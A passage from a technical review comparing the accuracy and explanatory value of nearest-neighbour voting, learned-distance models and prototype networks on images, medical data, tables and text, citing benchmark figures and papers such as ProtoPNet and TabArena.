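Among the leading embeddings, the accuracy gap between k-NN and the linear probe has stayed between 2.6 and 3.0 points. Because both methods now make fewer errors, the gap has grown slightly relative to the number of errors. k-NN makes 20% more errors than the linear probe with DINOv2 ViT-L/14, and 26% more with PEcore-G.

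The finished versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 seem to follow the same pattern, although their k-NN and linear-probe scores come from different papers. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) reports k-NN scores of 85.4% with the largest DINOv3 network and 86.4% with SigLIP 2. *DINOv3* reports linear-probe scores of 88.4% and 89.1%, which would make the gaps 3.0 and 2.7 points. These gaps are less reliable because the image sizes differed. Ranzinger and colleagues found that k-NN with DINOv3 works best on images 192 to 256 pixels wide and gets worse on larger ones, while the linear probe used images 512 pixels wide.

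Other results from 2026 show little sign of change. Ranzinger and colleagues' larger network, C-RADIOv4-H, reaches 86.6% with k-NN, slightly below PEcore-G. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% with a linear probe, also slightly below PEcore-G.

The smallest gap in the table, 1.2 points, is small mainly because the linear probe does badly. That embedding's k-NN accuracy is lower than DINOv2's. The masked autoencoder has a large gap because its k-NN accuracy is low. It is trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, which doesn't require it to place two photographs of the same kind of dog close together. A linear probe can still pick out the information that separates the classes, but the irrelevant numbers in the embedding distort the distances that k-NN relies on.

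An embedding's accuracy under a linear probe can rise while its k-NN accuracy falls. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues studied a way to save computation by starting training with a shallow network and adding layers later. With one version of this method, a large masked autoencoder improved from 66.3% to 68.1% under a linear probe, while its k-NN accuracy fell from 36.6% to 34.6%. Developers who want to show users the neighbours should therefore choose an embedding by its k-NN accuracy.

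The gap also depends on the training images. DINOv3 compares networks of the same kind trained on four collections. The gap was 6.0 points with a collection chosen to cover the whole variety of web images evenly, and 2.7 points with images chosen for their similarity to those in selected existing data sets. k-NN may therefore depend more than a linear probe on whether the embedding network has seen similar images before. This would put k-NN at a disadvantage on unusual kinds of medical scans, although the experiment did not include any.

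Some classifiers are more accurate than a linear probe. Volkov and colleagues compared k-NN on SigLIP 2 embeddings with networks trained specifically to classify ImageNet. k-NN scored 86.6%, slightly above EfficientNetV2 at 85.6%, but EVA-02 reached 90.1%. Incorrect labels do not explain the gap between k-NN and EVA-02. Around 20% of ImageNet's test labels have some kind of problem, so the team repeated the comparison on a subset with cleaner labels. k-NN scored 93.1% and EVA-02 scored 95.4%, so k-NN still made about 50% more errors.

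### Medical images

Retrieval seems to do better on medical images when the embedding network was trained on the same diagnoses. In 2019, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found that a vote of similar images, retrieved using a network's features, detected skin cancer about as accurately as the network's own predictions. This is probably because a network trained to separate diagnoses places lesions with the same diagnosis close together. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so its embeddings are less likely to group images by class.

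Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, tested k-NN on ten medical data sets from the MedMNIST collection, using general-purpose embeddings trained without medical images. They compared the results with the best ones reported in the paper that introduced MedMNIST, which came from ordinary networks trained on each data set. The table shows six of the ten data sets, with k-NN using an embedding trained on ImageNet.

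| Medical images | k-NN | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Retinal scans | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Breast ultrasound | 91.0% | 86.3% |
| Blood cells | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Tissue cells | 57.0% | 70.3% |

k-NN scores higher on eight of the ten data sets. However, the methods use different embeddings, so a better embedding could account for k-NN's advantage even if the vote among neighbors reduces accuracy.

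The scores also probably come from different images. MedMNIST's standard test set of retinal scans contains 1,000 images, so accuracy on it must be a multiple of 0.1%, but the exact figure for k-NN is 95.11%. If the k-NN scores come from MedMNIST's separate validation images, which are easier for some of the data sets, the 17-point lead on retinal scans may be largely due to the choice of images. The results show that k-NN can reach useful accuracy on several kinds of medical image with a network that was not trained on medical images, but they do not show that it matches an ordinary classifier.

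On the tissue cells, however, k-NN trails the ordinary network by 13 points, and none of the embeddings that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried came within 11 points of it. A hospital would therefore have to compare the two methods on its own images before relying on retrieval.

### Changing the stored cases

The classifier loses some accuracy, but developers can correct it case by case. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 classes to their system without training it. The system classified about 87% of images from those classes correctly, and its accuracy on the original classes hardly changed. In another test, they treated each of 10,000 plant and animal species in turn as newly discovered. Storing only five to ten images of the new species improved recognition substantially. A linear probe would need retraining to include a new class.

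Deleting an image is just as simple, whereas a hospital that used a linear probe and found a wrongly diagnosed scan would have to retrain the classifier without that scan.

In practice, removing one image rarely changes a prediction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that fewer than 0.6% of ImageNet's training images would, if individually removed from the store, change the prediction for at least one test image. Suppose four of a new scan's five neighbours are malignant and each has one vote. If a doctor deletes one of the four, the next closest scan takes its place, and at least three of the five votes are still for "malignant". She might conclude that the deleted scan did not matter, although it was one of the four that decided the prediction. To find out what the prediction depends on, she would have to delete several scans at once.

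Deleting an image from the store doesn't undo its effect on an embedding network that trained on it, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained theirs only on abstract patterns drawn by a computer program. All the real photographs were in the store, so deleting one removed its influence completely. But this reduced accuracy far more than voting does. k-NN on ImageNet reached 37.9% with the best of these embeddings, compared with 68.9% for a network of the same type trained on ImageNet.

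Such a system needs fairly little computing time and storage. In the same study, preparing the embeddings for k-NN took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, while training a linear classifier took the equivalent of four days. k-NN then took about twice as long as the linear classifier to classify the test images. The stored embeddings took up about 1,000 times as much space as the linear classifier, but this was only about two gigabytes for the whole of ImageNet, not counting the photographs.

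## Do they keep their accuracy on tables and text?

On tables, a plain vote of the nearest neighbours (k-NN) is far less accurate than other methods, but a vote based on a learned distance is about as accurate as boosted trees. On text, k-NN loses almost no accuracy if its embedding comes from a language model trained on the same task. The most accurate models for tables also use past cases, but a neural network makes their predictions, so their success doesn't show that a vote alone would be as accurate.

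### Plain k-NN on tables

Erickson and colleagues found that k-NN was the least accurate of the 16 kinds of model in the first version of TabArena. After tuning and ensembling, its Elo rating is 684, compared with 919 for linear models and 1292 for the EBM. At those ratings, k-NN should beat a linear model on only about one data set in five. On average, the best model for a data set has 45% less error than k-NN.

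One reason is that small differences on many irrelevant columns can outweigh large differences on the few that matter. Suppose only three of a loan table's forty columns matter, and the bank has put all the columns on the same scale. One past applicant matches the new one exactly on those three columns but differs by 1 on each of the other 37, so her squared distance is 37. Another differs by 2 on each of the three important columns but by only 0.8 on each of the rest. His squared distance is 12 + 23.7 = 35.7, so k-NN would rank him as the closer precedent.

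Billa and colleagues found a similar weakness on real data. In regression, the EBM and decision trees were less accurate when there were many features per training case, and k-NN's accuracy dropped the most. LASSO, a linear model that can set the weights of unhelpful features to zero, ranked higher on such data. Scholz and Wimmer had earlier ranked k-NN highly on small artificial tables with many features, so artificial data may overstate its accuracy. In classification, Billa and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between k-NN and most of the other interpretable methods. Plain k-NN is therefore not always a bad choice among interpretable models, but their study did not compare it with black-box models.

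An artificial data set in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* shows how much a better distance measure can improve accuracy. Each case has two features, x and y. The two classes alternate in stripes along x, and y is irrelevant. Most standard methods, including k-NN, were right less than 70% of the time on this data set and a harder variant. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), a 2004 method that learns how much each direction should count towards the distance, was right 98.1% of the time on the simple version.

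### ModernNCA and the learned distance

ModernNCA, which Han-Jia Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea with a neural network. The network turns each row into an embedding, and the model then predicts the new case by softmax voting, with a temperature of 1, over all the training rows instead of the nearest few.

If there were only three past applicants, at distances 1, 2 and 3, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the nearest had defaulted, the model would predict a 67% chance of default. In training, the model predicts each row's label from the other rows, and gradient descent adjusts the network to give the true labels more weight. Gradient descent works here because the weights, unlike an ordinary majority vote, change smoothly with the distances.

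ModernNCA has a rating of 1435 in Erickson and colleagues' paper, about 750 points above plain k-NN and 143 above the EBM. LightGBM has a higher rating, 1532, but the two are nearly the same average distance from the best model (an improvability of 8.4% for ModernNCA and 8.3% for LightGBM). On the June 2026 board, which Codesota reproduces, ModernNCA is rated 1390 and LightGBM 1433, a difference well within the margin of error. A vote of past cases can therefore be about as accurate on tables as boosted trees, which were the standard black box for years.

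These ratings are for several versions of ModernNCA combined, each with its own learned distance. The combined model is still a vote by the training rows, because a weighted average of several votes by the same rows is a vote with averaged weights.

The bigger obstacle to explaining the prediction is that so many past cases vote on it. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past applicants. The five nearest each have 8% of the vote, and the other 9,995 share the remaining 60%. If all five defaulted but nine-tenths of the remaining vote belongs to applicants who repaid, the model predicts "repay" with 54% of the vote. A loan officer who saw only the five nearest applicants would expect the opposite. The bank could limit the vote to the nearest few, but TabArena's ratings don't cover that version, so the bank would have to measure the accuracy again.

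### Networks that read past rows

TabR, a network that Yury Gorishniy and colleagues published in 2023, also learns a distance, but the retrieved rows alone don't determine its prediction. It finds the training rows nearest to the new case and computes a summary of their labels and of how each row differs from the new case. It then adds this summary to the new case's embedding and passes the result through further layers, which make the prediction. This makes TabR a retrieval-augmented classifier, and its list of neighbours is limited as an explanation in the same way as the list given to Gemini.

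TabDPT, a foundation model trained on real tables, does something similar on a larger scale. For each new case, it retrieves similar training rows and gives them to the network as context. The table sorts these models by what makes the prediction. The ratings are for tuned and ensembled models unless marked "default".

| Model | What makes the prediction | 2025 paper | June 2026 board |
|---|---|---|---|
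| Plain k-NN | Vote of the nearest rows | 684 | not in Codesota's copy |
| ModernNCA | Weighted vote of all training rows | 1435 | 1390 |
| TabR | Network that reads retrieved rows | not tested | not in Codesota's copy |
| TabDPT | Network that reads retrieved rows | 1298 (default) | 1459 |
| TabPFN-3 | Network that reads the training table | not yet released | 1673 (default) |

TabDPT's higher rating in 2026 comes partly from tuning and ensembling, which Erickson and colleagues had not applied to it. In 2025 it was the best of all the tested versions on seven of the 51 data sets, but its average improvability was 12.0%, worse than LightGBM's. On the 2026 board, TabDPT takes 287 seconds on a graphics processor to predict 1,000 cases, while LightGBM takes under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

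TabPFN-3 should beat ModernNCA on about five data sets out of six. Developers who insist that a vote among similar past cases make the decision therefore lose little accuracy relative to boosted trees, but more relative to the best model available. That second gap may have grown since June. Kalelioğlu, in *Tabular Models Benchmark* (October 2026), compared 13 models on 19 data sets and rated LimiX-2, a newer foundation model, 830 points above LightGBM. The size of that lead is doubtful because XGBoost finished below logistic regression in the same test, whereas on TabArena XGBoost is far ahead of logistic regression even with default settings. The test also left out ModernNCA.

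Foundation models process the training rows through attention, which *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* describes as how they are "learning to learn". For each new row, attention gives every available training row a weight and takes a weighted sum of what the network has computed about those rows. If the network did this once and summed only the labels, the result would be a vote much like ModernNCA's.

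However, a foundation model repeats this step through many layers, and the training rows also exchange information with one another. After a few layers, the network's representation of one past applicant partly reflects other applicants, so a large weight on her row doesn't mean her record decided the prediction. TabArena compares only accuracy and running time, and nobody seems to have shown that attention to rows explains a foundation model's predictions. As a basic test, researchers could delete the rows with the most attention and check whether the prediction changes more often than when they delete rows at random. This would take fairly little computation, because these models need no retraining when the table changes.

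### Wrapper boxes for text

With text, developers can get a good embedding by training a language model on the task in the usual way. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) did this, then replaced the part of the model that makes the final decision with a simple rule such as k-NN. They ran every training text through the trained model, took the activations just before its last layer, and averaged them over the words to get one embedding per text. The simple rule used these embeddings to classify new texts.

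For two text tasks, the table compares the accuracy of three language models with that of k-NN on their embeddings. ToxiGen consists of toxic and harmless statements, and e-SNLI of pairs of sentences. In e-SNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Language model | Original model | k-NN on its embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
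| ToxiGen | BART-large | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| e-SNLI | BART-large | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa-large | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5-large | 90.9% | 90.2% |

k-NN stays within one point of the original model every time, whereas on images it usually loses about three points to a linear probe. But equal accuracy can hide a change in the kind of mistake. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the original model recognised 74% of the toxic statements and k-NN only 68%, a statistically significant drop. k-NN made up for it by wrongly flagging fewer harmless statements, which are about three times as common. A website that mainly wants to catch abuse would be worse off with k-NN, despite its slightly higher accuracy.

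Su and colleagues also tried a much cruder rule that groups the training texts into two or three clusters and gives each new text the label of the nearest cluster. This rule scored less than one point below the original models on ToxiGen and at most 2.8 points below them on e-SNLI. If two or three clusters are nearly enough, the language model's embedding must already separate the classes before any neighbour votes.

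This also makes it hard to overturn a prediction by challenging individual precedents. Su and colleagues looked for a set of training texts whose removal would change a given k-NN prediction. They always found one, but it contained a median of 211 texts for ToxiGen and about 78 for e-SNLI. Overturning a typical ToxiGen decision would therefore mean discrediting around 200 precedents, and the embedding would still reflect the removed texts.

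Finally, the team tried four larger language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without training them on either task. The wrappers were much more accurate than these models alone, but the comparison is uneven because the wrappers could use thousands of labelled examples. The method also requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

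### Training the embedding for neighbours

Wrapper boxes use the embedding that ordinary training produces. Halder, Krapac and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification*, trained the embedding for k-NN instead. They trained BERT, an early language model, on pairs of texts until the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings was close to 1 if the texts belonged to the same class and close to 0 if they didn't.

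Their results include a comparison between k-NN and a linear classifier on the same fixed embedding, which was the most useful comparison for images. The last column gives the accuracy of BERT with ordinary training.

| Task | k-NN | Linear classifier, same embedding | Ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question, 6 classes | 97.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Type of question, 50 classes | 89.8% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
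| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Topic of a Wikipedia article | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Topic of a news story | 93.7% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Restaurant reviews, 5 ratings | 69.2% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

k-NN is at least as accurate as the linear classifier on five of the six tasks, and slightly behind on film reviews. The loss that k-NN suffers on images is therefore not an unavoidable cost of voting. It probably arises because networks such as DINOv2 learn without class labels. Text embeddings trained for general similarity have the same problem. Even with a linear classifier, such an embedding reached only 82.9% on the six types of question. Halder and colleagues got their best results on four of the six tasks by training the whole network further with an ordinary last layer, but the improvement over k-NN was only about one point at most.

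Examining the neighbours also revealed faults in the data. k-NN classified "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as a question about a number, and the four nearest training questions, one of them about California's gas tax, all had that label. The official label was "entity", which may be less accurate than k-NN's answer. In another case, the four neighbours were two questions that each appeared twice in the training set, so a user who counted four precedents would have overestimated the evidence.

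### Language models that look up examples

Researchers have also used neighbours to predict the next word. In 2020, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues stored the embedding of every passage in a language model's training text along with the word that came next. To predict a new word, their k-NN language model found similar stored passages and combined their votes with the network's own probabilities:

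*p* = λ · *p*(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · *p*(network)

With λ, the weight given to the neighbours, set at 0.25, a word that gets 80% of the neighbours' vote but only 20% from the network has a final probability of 35%. On Wikipedia articles, combining the two this way lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9 points to 15.79 without further training. The neighbours contributed a known share of each prediction, but the network supplied the rest, and each vote was about a single word rather than a judgement of a whole text.

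Developers can now put retrieved texts and their labels directly into a large language model's prompt and ask it to classify a new text, as Geirhos and colleagues did for photographs with Gemini. This would be a fairer comparison for Su and colleagues' wrappers than a large model given no examples, because both methods would use the labelled data, but the model's answer would not come from a vote that people can check.

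### Turning the vote into a network

*Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* tries to keep the vote and still train everything together. Its system, NN-kNN, is a neural network whose layers carry out the steps of k-NN. One layer computes how far the new case is from each stored case on each feature, and the next multiplies these differences by learned weights and adds them up to a total distance *D*. A stored case then becomes active to the degree

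σ((8/*B*) · (*b* − *D*) − 4), where σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*))

Here *b* is a radius that the network learns for each stored case, and *B* is the radius that every case starts with. If both are 1, a case at distance 0.25 has an activation of 0.88, one at 0.5 has 0.50, one at 0.6 has 0.31, and one at 1 has 0.02. The network multiplies each activation by a learned weight for that case and adds up the results for each class. Suppose the stored cases are a malignant tumour at 0.25 and two benign ones at 0.5 and 0.6. If every weight were 1, the malignant total would be 0.88 and the benign total 0.81, so the network would predict malignant. If it had learned a weight of 1.5 for the farther benign tumour, the benign total would be 0.97 and the prediction would change to benign.

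Ordinary k-NN always retrieves *k* cases, even if none is similar, whereas NN-kNN barely activates any case when a new case lies outside every stored case's radius. NN-kNN can also weight features differently for different stored cases. In the harder zebra data set, the stripes run along x in one region and along y in another. NN-kNN learned one set of weights that leaves out x and another that leaves out y, and its accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary network.

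The evidence for NN-kNN's accuracy is experimental, and the paper doesn't prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary neural network or always as accurate. The phrase "run like a neural network" in the title refers to how the system is built and trained. On five small real tables, NN-kNN beat an ordinary network on three and lost on two. Its largest win was on a table of wines, by 97.2% to 83.6%, but an earlier version of NN-kNN had reached 99.4% there, so the ordinary network was probably a weak baseline. The next table gives the results on images and film reviews, using the more accurate version of NN-kNN for each.

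| Data | Ordinary network | Plain k-NN on its embedding | NN-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 68.9% | 64.7% | 68.8% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 87.5% | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 37.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.5% |

NN-kNN comes close to the ordinary network's accuracy each time, but it is much better than plain k-NN on the same network's embedding only on CIFAR-10. The networks were small, so these results don't show that NN-kNN could match a strong modern classifier.

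The scores are probably too high as well, because the team stopped training when accuracy on the test set no longer improved, and reported results for the best settings they tried. They say some of the data sets were too small to set aside separate cases. That is reasonable for a table of 150 flowers, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is enough to set some aside. They treated the ordinary networks the same way, so the comparison is more reliable than the scores.

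Unlike plain k-NN, NN-kNN can leave the most similar cases out of its explanations, because it saves computation by comparing each new image or review with only a sample of the stored cases, usually 500. For CIFAR-10, that is 1% of the training images, so the most similar image will usually be missing from the sample. The cases it shows did produce the prediction, but a hospital using such a system could not tell a doctor that they were the closest in its archive.

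### When the result depends on the training snapshot

Stopping training at a different point can even reverse a comparison. In *GraphNNK*, Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) classified graphs (networks of points and links) from the NCI1 data set. They trained a neural network to embed each graph, then replaced its last layer with a vote of similar training graphs. Their rule finds the 50 nearest graphs and gives them non-negative weights so that their mixture best reproduces the new graph's position. A neighbour that adds nothing to the mixture gets a weight of zero, so near-copies such as the repeated questions in Halder and colleagues' data would count for less.

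Bolević and colleagues compared this vote with the ordinary last layer at two snapshots of the network. At the snapshot that did best on validation data, the vote was right 82.7% of the time and the ordinary layer 77.9%. At the last snapshot of training, the vote was generally less accurate than the ordinary layer, but they give no figures for this in the text. They conclude that the vote "consistently outperforms" the ordinary layer on well-optimised embeddings.

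Choosing a snapshot by its validation score is normal practice, so the win has some value. But it comes from a single data set, and the reversal shows that the vote depends on how well the distances happen to match the classes at that point in training. The paper's broader claim, that this kind of explanation does not reduce accuracy, would need support from several data sets and repeated training runs.

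## Do networks that compare inputs with stored prototypes keep accuracy and explain themselves?

The better prototype networks come within about four percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers, but their explanations are less reliable than they look. A prototype network compares each new image with a small set of examples that its developers fix during training, whereas a k-NN classifier searches a whole archive. Many prototype networks also compare parts of images, so a user can learn that a bird's head matched one stored head and its wing matched a stored wing. Rudin helped design the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet.

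### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each with its own embedding.
2. The network measures the distance between every patch and each of 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is the embedding of one patch, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
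3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest of the 49 for each prototype. This number measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears anywhere in the photograph.
4. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 similarities by learned weights and adds them up to a score for each species. The species with the highest score is the prediction.

The similarity between a patch and a prototype at distance *d* is

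log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the two match exactly. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. If these two prototypes were the only ones, the scores would be:

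Clay-coloured sparrow: (1 × 3.954) − (0.5 × 1.447) = 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: (1 × 1.447) − (0.5 × 3.954) = −0.53

These scores give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%. At the end of training, the developers refit the weights and push the negative ones towards zero, so that a species' score depends mainly on its own ten prototypes.

Training adjusts the prototypes along with the rest of the network. The loss falls when each training image has at least one patch near a prototype of its own species, and when its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The resulting prototype is only a list of numbers and may not match any photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of its species, so they have a real picture to display. They prove that this replacement cannot change a correct prediction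 if the prototypes move only a little and the correct species has a large enough lead.

### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Network | Without prototypes | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
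| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Adding prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest networks and lowered it for the others by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The plain ResNet-34 was the most accurate model, and the best single ProtoPNet made 12% more errors.

Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. The combined model still sums similarities, but it has three times as many prototypes to read, and combining plain networks usually improves their accuracy too. Cropping the photographs also helped, because someone had already marked where the bird was. The three single ProtoPNets tested on uncropped photographs scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, four to six points lower than on cropped ones.

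### Newer systems for photographs, X-rays and heart traces

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) returns to comparing whole images and uses only three stored images per class. It groups each class's training images into three clusters and stores the image nearest the centre of each. The network scores a new image for each class by adding up its similarities to that class's three stored images. Each class has its own score, so the network can report both a cat and a person in one photograph.

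The table compares SIC with ordinary networks and with ProtoPNets that the same team trained. Each X-ray score is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Images | Ordinary network | SIC | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 87.2% | 83.5% | 74.7% |
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.7% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Chest X-rays, with or without lung opacity | 79.8% | 79.1% | 78.7% |

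SIC makes 29% more errors than the ordinary network on dogs. The X-ray result is close to a tie, since a difference of 0.65 points could easily be chance with about 6,700 test images. The scores on everyday objects are less impressive than they look, because most photographs in that collection show only one or two of its 20 kinds of object. If the score counts every yes-or-no decision, a model that always predicted "no" would already do well. ProtoPNet's accuracy depends heavily on the training recipe. It scored only 49.2% on dogs with its original recipe, and the 74.7% in the table comes from a later one.

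Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *ProtoECGNet*, a prototype network for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It covers 71 labels, and several can apply to the same patient. This complicates training because ProtoPNet's loss makes an image differ from the prototypes of every class but its own, whereas a heart trace with two diagnoses should resemble the prototypes of both. The network has several branches, and its prototypes represent segments of real heart traces.

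Prototypes can also reduce accuracy on heart traces. In *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*, models without prototypes detected atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat, more accurately, although the paper's own prototype model narrowed the gap.

Sethi and colleagues also asked clinicians to review their prototypes. Clinicians can confirm that a stored segment is a good example of a diagnosis, but this cannot show that the network matched it to a new patient for a medically sensible reason. Prototypes can also be poor examples. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored the prototypes of a ProtoPNet for three-dimensional breast X-rays and generally found the benign ones more clinically meaningful than the malignant ones.

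### Similar to the network, but not to people

A prototype helps a person understand a prediction only if the network's measure of similarity matches the person's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network can rate two inputs as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look alike.

In their first experiment, they took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and changed some pixels, too slightly for people to notice, so that a prototype of a bird's head would match the bird's stomach better than its head. The network still predicted the correct species, but its explanation now likened the bird's stomach to a head. In a broader test, they tried to make any of the five best-matching prototypes match a different part of the picture. They succeeded for 99.5% of the test photographs with one network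 and 93% with another.

Somebody has to design such changes, so this experiment does not show that ordinary photographs produce absurd matches. In the second experiment, which tested a more ordinary problem, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. The networks correctly identified 80% to 82% of test photographs prepared in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the originals. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression to tell species apart, but a user could not have known this from looking at the matching heads and wings.

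A hospital could have the same problem if most of its malignant scans came from one machine. A doctor would see a tumour next to a similar tumour, but the match would depend partly on that machine's noise. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medicine than about birds, because people easily notice when a bird's head is matched to a stomach but may miss a bad match between two patches of tissue.

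Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that a network can classify birds without bird prototypes. They replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a newer prototype network, with patches from photographs of cars. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in one version of the network, but from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest version. In one prediction, a match between a bird's eye and a car's headlight contributed the most, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

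One plausible reason is that a linear layer can identify a species from its distances to many fixed points in the embedding, even if those points come from cars. A sailor can similarly work out a ship's position from its distances to several lighthouses, whatever the lighthouses look like. The network's good accuracy with real bird prototypes is therefore weak evidence that it recognises birds by the features people see in them.

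Baniecki and Biecek also warn of confirmation bias. People shown two patches side by side tend to find a resemblance, such as a wing and a car door both being black. In a test on skin lesions, the researchers also altered another prototype network so that it misdiagnosed certain images while the displayed explanation changed very little. These manipulations require access to the model, so they matter most to a hospital or court that buys a classifier from someone else.

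### Where the highlights fall

Even when a match is sensible, the network may have used a different part of the image from the one shown. To mark the matching region, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of values. This assumes each patch embedding describes only its own part of the photograph. But the layers of a convolutional network mix in information from neighbouring regions, and *ProtoMask* (2025) points out that current networks are often so deep that one patch embedding can depend on the whole image. Changing the background might therefore alter the similarity of a "head" patch, even though the rectangle contains only the head.

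Vision transformers, which also mix information across the whole image, can have the same problem. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two example photographs in which a ProtoPNet built on DINOv2 highlighted mostly the background.

Wolf and colleagues tested highlights on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds from which researchers can remove the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. One FunnyBirds score measures how well the importance an explanation gives to each part matches the effect of removing it. ProtoPNet scored 0.24 and SIC 0.72. BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and so cannot mix information between them, scored 0.76.

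SIC does better because Wolf and colleagues built it from B-cos layers, which have no added constants or standard non-linear functions. For any one image, the network reduces to one weight for each pixel value. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. However, the weights depend on the image, so the contributions account for this image's score but do not reliably predict what the score would be if part of the image changed.

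The resulting maps can reveal mistakes that people could not see from the stored images alone. For one stored image of a computer monitor, the map highlighted the keyboard as well as the screen, so the network had partly learned to recognise desks with keyboards. The maps were less useful for chest X-rays. For each class, two of the three maps highlighted most of the image, so a doctor could learn little from them about what the network used.

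### How many prototypes a sufficient explanation needs

Users normally see only a few of the best-matching prototypes, and these may not determine the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network that uses five prototypes to distinguish two species of penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
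|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for emperor | | | 47 | 137 |
| Total for royal | | | 115 | 115 |

If the display shows only the best match, it shows a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8 for both images, but the network predicts "royal" for the first and "emperor" for the second.

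Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every possible input that fits it would receive the same prediction. Their "abductive latent explanations" meet this standard using the network's internal values instead of pixels. A list of the best-matching prototypes shows how similar each one is to the input, and implies that no other prototype is more similar than the weakest match listed.

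For image 1, the royal's beak is not enough to guarantee the prediction, because the other four similarities could be anything up to 8. Adding the second-best match, the emperor's neck patch at 3, is enough, because the remaining three similarities can then be at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the black back are both at 3 and the royal's crest is at 0. The totals are then 95 for royal and 81 for emperor, so the prediction is certain. The user therefore needs to see the neck patch, even though it is evidence for the wrong species.

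Soria and colleagues then trained real ProtoPNets and added prototypes to each explanation, in order from the best match down, until it was sufficient. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed on four of their seven data sets.

| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Car models | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
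| Breeds of pet | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Bird species | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

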